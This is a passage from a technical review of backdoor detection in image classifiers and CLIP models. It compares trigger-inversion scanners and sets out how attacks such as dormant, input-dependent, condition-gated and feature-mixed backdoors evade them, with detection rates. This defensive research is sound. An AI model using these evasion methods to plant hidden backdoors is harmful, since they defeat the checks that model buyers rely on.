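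Style transfer is even less like a patch. The DFST (Deep Feature Space Trojan) attack uses a CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style into another. It might give a daytime street the light of a sunset. The scene stays the same, but almost every pixel changes, and each pixel's new colour depends on what it shows. The sky may turn orange and the road grey, wherever they are in the image, whereas a mask and pattern can only assign changes to positions. Wang and colleagues (2022) use DFST as an example of what pixel-space scanners cannot represent. Their argument is convincing, but they did not include DFST in their tests, so they give no detection rate for it.

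However, a scanner can detect a backdoor without reproducing the planted trigger if it finds a small change that has the same effect. Such a change sometimes exists for whole-image triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged eight of the 20 WaNet models and one of the 20 clean ones, so a small patch probably did much the same as the warp in roughly a third of the WaNet models. This may be because these networks had learned to react to local traces of the warp, such as a certain kind of bent edge, which a few well-chosen pixels can imitate. K-Arm had similar results on other data, catching five of ten WaNet models for handwritten digits and four of ten for traffic signs.

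Overlays may be easier to find. Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often the candidates from Neural Cleanse worked on new images, using one type of network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Planted trigger | Success rate of the candidate trigger |
|---|---|
| Patch | 92% |
| Blend (faint picture) | 91% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 90% |
| Photo filters | 64–74% |
| WaNet | 62% |
| BppAttack (fewer brightness levels) | 56% |

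For the two overlays, the candidates worked almost as well as for a patch. But a scan detects a backdoor only if the candidate is also unusually small, and the paper does not report the sizes. For filters, warps and reduced brightness levels, the success rates are far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse targets during its search. Either the search never reached that level, or the candidates worked on the hundred clean images available but not on others.

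### Triggers that change from image to image

A dynamic trigger changes its position or pattern from one input to the next. A change of position alone poses little problem for inversion if the trigger works in every position separately. Yao, one of the inventors of Neural Cleanse, describes a test of this kind on the traffic-sign model in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020). Yao planted nine white squares that all led to the same target class, with one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre. Each square worked on more than 90% of images.

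Neural Cleanse found one of the nine square triggers. Finding one is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but not to repair the model, because retraining it to ignore one square leaves others in place. Three rounds of scanning and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

A change of pattern is much harder to deal with. In the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2020, a second network generates a new pattern for each image. Written in the notation of the blending equation, the attack is

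x′ = (1 − m(x)) · x + m(x) · Δ(x)

The mask and the pattern now depend on the image x, so the attacker never trained the model to react to the single pair that the scan looks for.

Suppose the model reacts to pattern A only on the first image and to pattern B only on the second. If the optimiser finds pattern A, only the first image moves into the target class. The next step has to improve the result on the second image, and may well destroy pattern A. With a hundred images, the same pixels have to work on all of them, so the optimiser ends up with a pattern about as large as the one it finds in a clean model.

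The test results are consistent with this. K-Arm caught two of the 20 Input-Aware models and ABS caught three. DeepInspect caught four, but it also flagged two clean models. The backdoors worked well, with the trigger succeeding on about 92% of images in the experiments of Wang and colleagues (2022). WaNet's warp also changes each image differently, yet K-Arm caught nine of the WaNet models. This may be because WaNet applies the same warp to every image, which can leave similar traces in all of them, while the Input-Aware attack has no such common rule.

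In ISSBA, an attack that Li and colleagues published in 2021, a network computes noise too faint to see for each image, so the trigger covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next. By the reasoning above, pixel-space scanners should do badly on it. Wang and colleagues tested only their own detector on ISSBA, so their results do not show how K-Arm or ABS would have done. Their detector, which works on the model's internal activations, caught four of five backdoored models.

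### Triggers that belong in the scene

A semantic trigger is something that could be in the photograph anyway, so the attacker can wear sunglasses in front of the camera instead of editing the image. Yao tested this with photographs of volunteers and face recognisers trained to respond to an everyday object as a trigger. The six triggers that worked reliably were coloured dots, a sticker, a bandana, sunglasses and two temporary face tattoos, one an outline and the other filled in. Neural Cleanse flagged only the model with the outline tattoo.

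Yao attributes this to size, since the outline tattoo changes the image least. This is probably right for the sunglasses and the bandana, but less convincing for the dots and the filled-in tattoo, which the dissertation describes as small. Another difficulty is that real objects shift to different pixels when the person turns their head, and their colours change with the light. A mask that fits the tattoo in one photograph will be slightly off in the next, so the candidate trigger has to be larger than the tattoo to work on all the photographs.

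Everyday objects also have a disadvantage for the attacker. The model learns to react to a kind of object rather than one exact pattern, so similar objects can set off the backdoor by accident. Yao tried 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands and scarves, on the models with the bandana trigger. More than half of the accessories activated the backdoor in over 50% of photographs. For the sunglasses, the rate was about 20% on average. Someone who tests such a model on varied photographs may notice that it identifies everyone in a hat as the same person, and can find the backdoor without any optimisation. But this only works if the test photographs contain the right objects.

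In a composite backdoor, the trigger is a combination of elements that are each harmless alone, such as two particular objects or people in the same image. To add the trigger to an ordinary image, a mask would have to paint in at least one whole object, which takes up a lot of pixels. The pattern also varies, since any picture of the object will do. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reports that existing defences can detect composite backdoors, but this claim is about backdoor defences in general, not pixel-space inversion in particular.

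Their own attack, the horizontal class backdoor, is harder to detect. It needs a trigger and also an innocuous feature, a natural property of the image that has nothing to do with the model's task. A face recogniser might mistake someone for an administrator if they wear sunglasses and smile, but not if they wear sunglasses and look serious. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, y its correct class and t the target class, the model behaves as follows:

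- f(T(x)) = t if x has the innocuous feature
- f(T(x)) = y if x does not have it

Without the trigger, the model classifies both kinds of image correctly.

In one of the experiments, the model recognised traffic signs, the trigger was a small white square, and the innocuous feature was simulated rain. When the attacker controlled training, adding the square made the model assign 99.2% of rainy images to the target class, but only 0.6% of the others. The model's accuracy on clean images was 97.9%, compared with 98.2% without an attack.

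The white square fits the blending equation exactly. But as with a source-specific backdoor, the planted trigger works on only some of the clean images, here the rainy ones, so the candidate trigger has to grow until it works on the rest too. It might do this by adding something like rain, but that also takes a large mask.

Ma and colleagues trained 20 such models, half for traffic signs with rain as the innocuous feature and half for faces with eyeglasses. They scanned each model 20 times with Neural Cleanse, and none of the 400 scans detected a backdoor. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, depending on the set-up, below the threshold of 2. The candidate triggers did not resemble the white square in shape or position. ABS also failed. Neural Cleanse usually finds a small white square easily, so the added condition must have caused it to fail here.

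Searching each pair of classes separately, the remedy for source-specific backdoors, does not help here, because every class contains both rainy and dry images. Ma and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this when they also tried MOTH, a repair method that inverts triggers for pairs of classes and then retrains the model to resist them. On traffic-sign models whose attacker had supplied only the training data, the backdoor still worked 91.6% of the time after the repair. Where the attacker had controlled the training, MOTH removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy on clean images to 47.4%, which makes the model useless.

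A defender could instead sort the clean images by natural features and run a separate search on each group. The white square works on nearly every rainy image, so a search that used only those should find it. Ma and colleagues did not test this. However, the defender does not know which feature matters, and the list of possible features (weather, time of day, glasses, facial expression, background) is open-ended. Each new feature also multiplies the number of searches. The clean images may not include the feature at all. Ma and colleagues made sure that the scanner had some images with it, but a defender with a few photographs taken on a dry day would have no rainy images.

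An attacker can also combine an innocuous feature with a semantic trigger. Ma and colleagues trained an object detector that missed a person in a certain blue T-shirt, but only when it rained. Both problems would affect a scan of that model.

### Backdoors that are not active yet

Most organisations that use a large image model download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task with a small amount of data. This is called transfer learning, and it lets an attacker plant a dormant backdoor, which works only after the model has been adapted.

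The first of these attacks was the Latent Backdoor of 2019, which Yao's dissertation also describes. ("Latent" can also refer in this field to triggers in a model's internal activations.) Suppose a company wants to build a face recogniser for its staff, and an attacker wants to pass as one of the employees. The attacker publishes a general face recogniser that does not include this employee among its classes, but in which the trigger produces nearly the same internal activations as a photograph of the employee. When the company adds its staff to this model as new classes, it unknowingly completes the backdoor, because the last layers learn to connect those activations with the employee's name.

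A scan of the published model cannot find this backdoor, because the target class is not among the model's classes. A mask and a pattern could represent the trigger, but there is no t for which to minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)). Neural Cleanse found nothing in Yao's test. It also found nothing in an adapted model whose classes did not include the target person.

Once the model includes the target class, the backdoor is active and a scan could find it. Yao reports that Neural Cleanse still fell short, since its candidate differed greatly from the planted trigger. Yao suggests this is because the search runs from the pixels to the final class, whereas the attacker's manipulation ends at an intermediate layer. But the planted trigger does change the final class in the adapted model, so this does not fully explain the miss. A candidate that looks different may still be small enough for Neural Cleanse to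 flag the model, and the dissertation does not give an anomaly index for this test.

The Latent Backdoor survives only if the buyer does not retrain the manipulated layers. In a network with 16 layers, Yao placed the backdoor in the 14th, and retraining any earlier layer reduced its success rate to zero. Buyers can protect themselves by retraining more of the network, although this lowers accuracy if they have little data.

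BadBone, a 2026 attack, targets buyers who adapt a model through prompt learning, which learns an addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the backdoor activates only when the learned prompt and the trigger are both present. In one test, the trigger alone worked on 0.10% of images, the same rate as in a clean model. After prompt learning, it worked close to 99% of the time.

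Neural Cleanse and ABS passed all six poisoned models as clean. This was not a mistake in the usual sense, because the backdoor was not yet active and the trigger had no more effect than in a clean model. MNTD, which learns to tell clean from backdoored models by their outputs, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. Poisoning can therefore leave some traces before the backdoor is active, but not the kind that trigger inversion is designed to find.

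The buyer could scan the model again after adapting it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attack that survives even when the buyer retrains the whole network. The attacker plants an active backdoor, then suppresses it before publishing the model. In the main test, a network trained on ordinary photographs was adapted to classify 45 kinds of aerial scene. The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before the adaptation and on 87% afterwards. The Latent Backdoor reached only 2% in the same test.

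Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five models before the adaptation and one of the five afterwards, but in that one the attacker's target class was not among the five classes the scan ranked most suspicious. DECREE, an inversion method for pretrained networks that do not yet have classes, flagged none of the ten backdoored models. Neither method flagged any of the ten clean models.

Dormancy cannot explain the misses after the adaptation, since the backdoor was active by then. The form of the trigger is a more likely reason. Poison-then-Hide adds faint noise to the whole image, limiting how much each pixel may change but not how many pixels do. A scan after the adaptation therefore runs into the same difficulty as with other whole-image triggers. The published results for BadBone cover only the period before activation. Help Net Security says that the trigger for a standard backdoor is often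 a small patch but does not describe BadBone's trigger, so it is hard to predict how a scan after activation would do.

One detector, CLIP-Inspector, did work against Poison-then-Hide. It also reconstructs triggers, but it was designed for CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, and it uses images from outside the model's task. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger then reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% and kept accuracy at 95%. CLIP-Inspector does not apply to the other kinds of network that Jin and colleagues attacked.

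These attacks also depend on how well the attacker guesses what the buyer will use the model for. Jin and colleagues prepared one for photographs of house numbers, and its trigger made the model assign 45% of images from other classes to the target class. When the buyer adapted the model to handwritten digits instead, the share fell to 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same. In one test of BadBone where the attacker's practice data was too different from the buyer's, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was so poor at its real task that the buyer would have noticed.

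## Searching in feature space instead of pixels

A warp or a photo filter changes the pixels of each image differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it on every image. A backdoored network still gives all the triggered images the same answer, so they must come to have something in common somewhere between input and output. With a feature-space trigger, this is a shift in the internal activations (the numbers that the network's layers compute from the image) that is the same for every image. The main defense against triggers that are not patches is to search for this common shift.

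Suppose that a layer near the end of a network outputs only six activations. These are invented values for two images before and after a warp:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, clean | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Image A, warped | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Image B, clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Image B, warped | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

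The first four activations depend on what the image shows, and the warp barely affects them. The warp raises the last two to about 4.1 and 3.0 in both images. A mask over these two activations, with the pattern (4.1, 3.0), describes the trigger compactly, which no mask over the pixels can do.

### A mask over the activations

FeatureRE, the detector that Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed, cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into activations a, and the second part, B, turns the activations into an answer. The blending equation now applies to the activations:

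a′ = (1 − m) · a + m · t

Without further conditions, this search would succeed on any classifier, because the optimiser could simply write in the activations that an honest model produces for the class in question. FeatureRE therefore also looks for a way of altering images that produces the pattern. This is a transformation F, for which it trains a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and returns another of the same size. The pattern t is the average of the masked activations over the transformed images. For each candidate target class, the optimiser adjusts F and m to lower the cross-entropy of B(a′), subject to three constraints:

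- The transformed images stay close to the originals, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after standardising the pixel values.
- The masked activations vary little between transformed images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask covers at most 5% of the activations.

The second constraint expresses the method's main assumption, which Wang and colleagues call orthogonality. They assume that some activations carry the backdoor and others carry the image's ordinary content, and that changing one group does not alter the other's effect. To check this, they plotted the activations of CIFAR-10 models infected by six attacks, using one axis for the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values on that axis and formed a flat sheet in the plot, while the clean images did not.

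FeatureRE flags a class if writing the pattern into the activations of clean images makes the network assign more than 80% of them to that class. Neural Cleanse requires a fixed success rate and compares trigger sizes across classes, whereas FeatureRE limits the sizes and checks how high the success rate gets. Because FeatureRE doesn't compare classes, it can also find all-to-all backdoors, which have a different target for each original class. It caught nine out of ten of these.

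With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE did far better on CIFAR-10 than the pixel-space scanners. It detected all 20 models with patch triggers, 18 of 20 with filters, 18 of 20 with WaNet's warp and 19 of 20 with Input-Aware triggers. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. It also detected nine of ten WaNet models trained on handwritten digits and eight of ten trained on traffic signs. Its accuracy fell considerably with fewer than ten images per class.

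FeatureRE was weaker against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters training images but leaves their labels correct. It detected eight of ten models backdoored this way. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, which would also explain why the attack's trigger worked on only 87% of images.

### Learning the space in which the trigger is simple

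UNICORN, from Wang and colleagues (2023), keeps the mask and pattern on the input side but first translates the image into different coordinates:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

Here φ is an invertible transformation and φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the original blending equation. With a suitable φ, the equation can also represent a black-and-white filter, which the original cannot.

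A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 60 can also be written as an average brightness of 120, a red difference of +80 and a blue difference of −60. (Green follows from these, since 3 × 120 − 200 − 60 = 100.) A mask that covers the two differences and a pattern that sets them to zero change the pixel to (120, 0, 0), which converts back to red 120, green 120 and blue 120, a grey. The same mask and pattern turn every pixel of every image grey.

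The defender does not know which coordinates suit the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two U-Nets while it searches for m and Δ. Applying φ and then its inverse to an image must return almost the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new space, so φ has to concentrate the trigger in a smaller share of the values than the two thirds used in the colour example. The altered image must also score above 0.85 against the original on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

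UNICORN also uses a constraint that resembles FeatureRE's orthogonality. It combines the suspicious activations from an image containing the candidate trigger with the remaining activations from a different, clean image, and the model must still choose the target class. When Wang and colleagues tested this with a planted patch trigger, the model chose the target class for 95% of these mixtures.

With this constraint, the candidates worked on about 94% of new images, compared with 65% without it, averaged over eight attacks on one type of network trained on CIFAR-10. But the constraint does little without the learned coordinates. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, detection accuracy on models with a filter trigger rose only from 52.5% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%.

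UNICORN flags a model if the candidate trigger for any class succeeds on more than 90% of images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 19 of 20 patch models, all 20 models with one Instagram filter and 18 of 20 WaNet models, with one false alarm among 20 clean models. A broader test covered nine network structures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The candidates had an average success rate of 95.6%, but all of the models were backdoored, so this test shows that UNICORN can find working triggers, not that it can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

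### Separating the features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both search for one target class at a time. BTI-DBF, published in 2024, first divides the activations into ordinary and suspicious ones, which does not require a target class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe the division as a search for a mask m over the activations a that minimises

ℓ(y, C(a · m)) − ℓ(y, C(a · (1 − m)))

C is the final classification layer and y is the image's correct class. The first term is low when the activations kept by the mask are enough for C to predict y. The second term lowers the total further when the remaining activations lead C to predict a wrong class. In the six-activation example, the mask should keep the first four and leave out the last two. BTI-DBF then trains a network to alter images so that the ordinary features change as little as possible and the suspicious ones as much as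 possible.

Xu and colleagues found that this division often fails, because nothing in the formula keeps the mask small. They argue that the optimiser concentrates on the first term, fills the mask with ones, and leaves nothing in the suspicious group. The formula alone does not guarantee this outcome, since the second term still rewards a group of activations that actively misleads the classifier. But the fix that they propose, a penalty on mask size, had a clear effect. These are the numbers of CIFAR-10 models flagged, out of 20 of each kind:

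| Models | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 5 | 18 |
| Blend | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 7 | 18 |
| Input-Aware | 19 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 20 | 20 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 0 |

The results come from the inventors of a competing method. However, they fixed the rival method and used the stronger version in their main comparison, which is more generous than usual.

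Their own detector, BAN, divides the activations with the same penalised formula, but it also disturbs the network. It multiplies every weight and bias by a number close to 1 (for example, between 0.7 and 1.3 for CIFAR-10 models), chosen to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. The resulting mistakes spread over all classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them fall into the target class, because the disturbance partly activates the shortcut that the trigger normally activates.

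The disturbance alone gave results that varied a lot between runs. BAN therefore passes only the suspicious activations of the disturbed model to the final layer. This hardly affects a clean model's predictions but pushes a backdoored model's predictions further towards the target class. BAN flags the model if the predictions concentrate in one class. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so the defender gets a verdict and a target class but no pattern to inspect.

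### Backdoors that do not stand out enough

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 models of each type for every attack. Adding up the three types gives the number of models flagged out of 60:

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with size penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
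| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The newer methods are much better at finding the triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. But FeatureRE, UNICORN and the repaired BTI-DBF all found fewer patch backdoors than Neural Cleanse, and each raised false alarms where Neural Cleanse raised none. Xu and colleagues attribute the missed patches to how weakly these backdoors show in the activations. For several attacks, they separated the suspicious activations from the ordinary ones and measured how badly the suspicious ones alone misled the classifier. The effect was much weaker for BadNets than for the other attacks. Methods designed for warps and image-dependent patterns search only for strong, clearly separate features, so they can overlook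 a simple white square.

A defender who replaces the pixel-space scan with a feature-space scan may miss some of the easiest backdoors, so running both makes sense. BAN did well on both kinds of trigger, although it detected slightly fewer Blend models than Neural Cleanse.

The comparison also shows how sensitive the methods are to their settings. FeatureRE's default settings did not work even for BadNets, so Xu and colleagues loosened its constraints. UNICORN's defaults had the opposite problem and flagged every model, including the clean ones. Even after adjustment, UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models, compared with one in 20 in the original UNICORN paper. Better settings may exist for these networks, but a defender with a single unfamiliar model has no known clean and backdoored models to tune them on.

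In this comparison, BAN's accuracy averaged 97% and the repaired BTI-DBF's about 86%. (The abstract gives BAN's advantage as 9.99%, which does not quite match the paper's table.) On larger image sets, Xu and colleagues compared only these two methods and the original BTI-DBF. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN detected all ten WaNet and all ten Input-Aware models and flagged none of the ten clean ones. It needed a smaller limit on the disturbance there, 10% instead of 30%, because a larger disturbance would have destroyed the network. The defender has to choose this limit too.

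### A backdoor that bypasses the image features

A feature-space scan can detect a backdoor only if it examines activations that the backdoor changes. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that hardly changes the activations previous methods examine.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. It classifies an image by comparing the image encoder's output with the text encoder's output for each class name. In CoCoOp, the form of prompt tuning studied here, a company leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small network that uses the image to generate additional input for the text encoder. The text encoder processes this input together with each class name.

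A dishonest provider can plant the backdoor in the small network. In the BadCLIP attack, the trigger changes the image encoder's output only slightly, but the small network amplifies the change. This shifts the text encoder's outputs so that the target class fits the image best. Jindal and colleagues argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN would fail here because both methods are based on the assumption that the image features determine the class. Their argument is plausible, but they did not run either method.

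CLIP-Inspector returns to the pixels but gives up the mask. For each class c, it searches for a single perturbation δ, added to every image, that maximises the average of

score of c − highest score of any other class

No pixel value may change by more than 4 out of 255. The scan makes one pass, in 32 steps, through 1,000 unlabelled photographs of things outside the candidate classes. These photographs suffice because the backdoor also works on images unrelated to the model's task. With images from the task itself, the candidates for BadCLIP's target classes succeeded 98.6% of the time instead of 95.3%. The number of images matters more, since with only 100 the success rate fell to about 60%.

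For each class, CLIP-Inspector then combines the candidate's success rate on held-out images with a measure of how easily the optimiser reached it. It flags the model if one class stands out from the rest. Jindal and colleagues tested it on one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten image collections. The attacks were BadCLIP, Blend, WaNet and SIBA, which makes faint changes to a small share of the pixels. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.973. It missed two backdoored models and flagged one clean model.

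Because 40 of the 50 models were backdoored, a scanner that flagged every model would have been right 80% of the time, and ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. The search was also limited to 50 candidate classes, which always included the target. A defender with a 1,000-class model would have to search all 1,000 or risk missing the target. All three errors occurred on datasets where the model had trouble telling the classes apart, such as types of aircraft.

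The threshold also has limited statistical justification. CLIP-Inspector flags a class if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of 50 harmless classes were normally distributed, the highest would exceed that threshold in about two thirds of clean models. CLIP-Inspector flagged only one of the ten clean models, so the scores evidently are not normally distributed. Jindal and colleagues recommend using known clean and backdoored models to set the threshold where these are available.

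### Why a 99% success rate proves nothing

Jindal and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the same models. Its candidates for the attacker's target class worked more than 99% of the time, whether or not the model had a backdoor. These are the results for Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects, with the size of each mask also given as a share of the largest mask for any other class:

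| Model | Neural Cleanse: success | Neural Cleanse: mask size | Share of largest other mask | CLIP-Inspector: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.6% | 9,875 | 57% | 7.5% |
| BadCLIP | 99.5% | 3,836 | 22% | 94.7% |
| Blend | 99.3% | 575 | 3% | 99.0% |
| SIBA | 99.5% | 2,861 | 17% | 92.7% |
| WaNet | 99.5% | 4,896 | 27% | 73.3% |

The success rates are high because Neural Cleanse lets the mask grow until the candidate trigger moves more than 99% of the images into the target class. CLIP-Inspector fixes the maximum change in advance, which makes the success rate informative. Under that limit, the optimiser found a good candidate for the target class in the backdoored models but not in the clean one.

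The mask sizes in the table differ in the expected direction, but Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only one of the four backdoored Caltech101 models. Its ROC-AUC over all 50 models was 0.495, no better than guessing. This is probably because mask sizes varied so much between ordinary classes that even a much smaller mask was not an outlier. The published figures cannot confirm this because they compare each mask only with the largest one.

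A retraining experiment gives better evidence that CLIP-Inspector's candidates have effects similar to those of the planted triggers. Jindal and colleagues retrained the backdoored models on correctly labeled images with the candidate added, which reduced the planted trigger's average success rate from 84% to 6%. Retraining with a random perturbation reduced it only to 53%, and with a candidate for the wrong class only to 47%, so the full reduction depended on having the right candidate.

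### What the searches cost

FeatureRE has to train a U-Net during each search, and UNICORN has to train two. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues (2022) report that FeatureRE took 530.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 8,934.5 seconds (about two and a half hours) on ImageNet. The ImageNet set had 200 classes instead of the full 1,000, and both times already reflect the time saved by K-Arm scheduling.

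Without that saving, the time could be much longer. Xu and colleagues found that FeatureRE took over two hours for a single class of their own 200-class ImageNet subset, and estimated more than 400 hours for a complete scan. They measured the following times in seconds for the same type of network:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | 298 | over 1,440,000 (estimate) |
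| BTI-DBF | 77 | 5,793 |
| BAN | 56 | 1,133 |

The network's structure also affects the running time. On DenseNet121, a network with many more layers, FeatureRE took 6,054 seconds for CIFAR-10, while BAN took 134 seconds. BAN and BTI-DBF save most of their time by not searching class by class. CLIP-Inspector searches class by class, but each search is short, so it can scan 50 classes in less than an hour, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse on the same graphics card.

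### New assumptions for old ones

Feature-space methods assume that the backdoor's activations are largely separate from those of ordinary features, rather than that the trigger overwrites a few fixed pixels. An attacker who controls training can reduce this separation. Wang and colleagues (2022) added a training penalty that mixed the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%. The model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, but a buyer without a comparable clean model might not notice.

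SSDT, an attack published in 2024, combines a source-specific backdoor with triggers that change from image to image. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of 20 SSDT models, while the repaired BTI-DBF and BAN detected all 20. They attribute the failures to backdoor features that lie close to ordinary ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BTI-DBF also relies on separating backdoor features from ordinary ones. SSDT was designed to hide differences in the activations, not to resist BAN's disturbance of the weights, so these results do not show how well BAN would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

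Jindal and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their detector, CLIP-Inspector. They trained models to react to the exact trigger but not to slightly altered versions, which makes it harder for an optimiser to approach the trigger gradually. By their count, CLIP-Inspector still found eight of ten backdoors. They excluded one model because its candidate trigger worked on less than half of the images, but the same rule should also exclude a second model, which leaves seven. The adaptation also weakened the attack, lowering the planted trigger's success rate from 99% to 64%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation would harm the attacker, but one attack is not enough to establish that.

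Some of these methods also still assume a small trigger, though in a different form. FeatureRE and UNICORN require the altered image to resemble the original, and CLIP-Inspector allows only faint changes. Semantic triggers such as sunglasses or a blue T-shirt may exceed all of these limits. A scanner could still find a fainter substitute, as CLIP-Inspector did for the clearly visible Blend trigger, but none of these five methods was tested on a semantic trigger.

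## When the search misses a trigger that is there

A scan can miss even a plain white square, which a mask and a pattern can represent exactly. Gradient descent can get stuck at a local optimum, a point from which no small step lowers the loss. If the search for the target class ends at such a point, its candidate trigger may be about as large as those for the other classes, even though a much smaller one exists. This can happen by accident, because of how the standard method combines the mask and the pattern, or because an attacker has made the planted trigger hard to reach.

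### How the mask and the pattern block each other

The blending equation changes a pixel of brightness x by

m · (Δ − x)

Suppose that x is 100, the planted trigger would make the pixel white (255), and the search starts with a pattern value Δ of 50. Raising the mask value m would darken the pixel when it needs to be brighter, so the optimiser lowers m, and the penalty on trigger size pushes m the same way. Δ should rise towards 255, but when m is 0.01, raising Δ by one level changes the pixel by only a hundredth of a level, so the gradient for Δ is small. Adam partly compensates by rescaling small gradients, but once m reaches zero, the gradient for Δ is zero too, and rescaling has no effect. The mask value then stays at zero, although m = 1 and Δ = 255 would be a better solution.

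Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), attribute many failed searches to the multiplication of the mask by the pattern. They started from the best trigger, moved away from it in two random directions and plotted the loss at each position. For Neural Cleanse, the surface has several separate dips, and an optimiser can end up in any of them. But the plot shows only two dimensions. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the mask and pattern together contain about 200,000 values, so the loss may still fall in some other direction from what looks like the bottom of a dip.

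A test on a clean CIFAR-10 model gives more direct evidence. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find a trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. It changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. Many of the mask values were below 0.1, so they barely altered the picture, but the trigger still depended on them. When they removed the weakest changes step by step, the success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels. Their own method found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of the images, so Neural Cleanse had missed a much better solution.

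### Searching without a mask

Their method, which later papers call Pixel, drops the mask and searches for the change in each pixel directly:

x′ = clip(x + 255 · s(p) − 255 · s(n)), where s(b) = ½ (tanh(b) + 1)

The optimiser adjusts two numbers for every pixel and colour channel, p for brightening and n for darkening. The function s maps each number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255. An input of −3 to s gives a change of less than one brightness level, 0 gives half the range, and 3 gives almost all of it. The penalty on trigger size sums the largest change among the three colour channels at each pixel.

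The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at "no change" or "full change" and still move away later if that lowers the loss. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would not let a pixel settle at "no change" in this way, because "no change" would lie in the middle, where the curve is steepest. With two curves, a pixel stays unchanged when both p and n are on their flat left-hand ends.

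Pixel adds a fixed amount to the image instead of overwriting it. It can still turn a pixel white or black on every image, since a large enough change always reaches the limit of the brightness range. It cannot reproduce a mid-grey square exactly, because the amount needed depends on the original brightness, but a black or white substitute may work as well.

Tao and colleagues compared the two searches on clean models:

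| Test | Neural Cleanse | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all class pairs: success rate | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, with Neural Cleanse triggers cut to Pixel's size | 39.8% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, eight class pairs: success rate | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet: pixels changed | 25,688–29,165 | 432–822 |
| ImageNet: time per trigger | about 9 minutes | about 4 minutes |

These improvements are large, but they concern natural triggers, which are small input changes that make a model without a backdoor predict a particular class. The gain in detecting backdoors was much smaller. When Tao and colleagues replaced the optimiser in K-Arm with theirs, its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2%, from close to 90%.

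A better optimiser finds smaller triggers for the harmless classes too, so it improves detection only if the trigger for the target class shrinks by more than the others. In an ordinary model for recognising house numbers, the average trigger size was 55 with Neural Cleanse and 33 with Pixel. The target class's trigger evidently did shrink by more in some cases, such as one TrojAI model where Neural Cleanse needed 381 pixels to imitate the planted trigger and Pixel needed 86.

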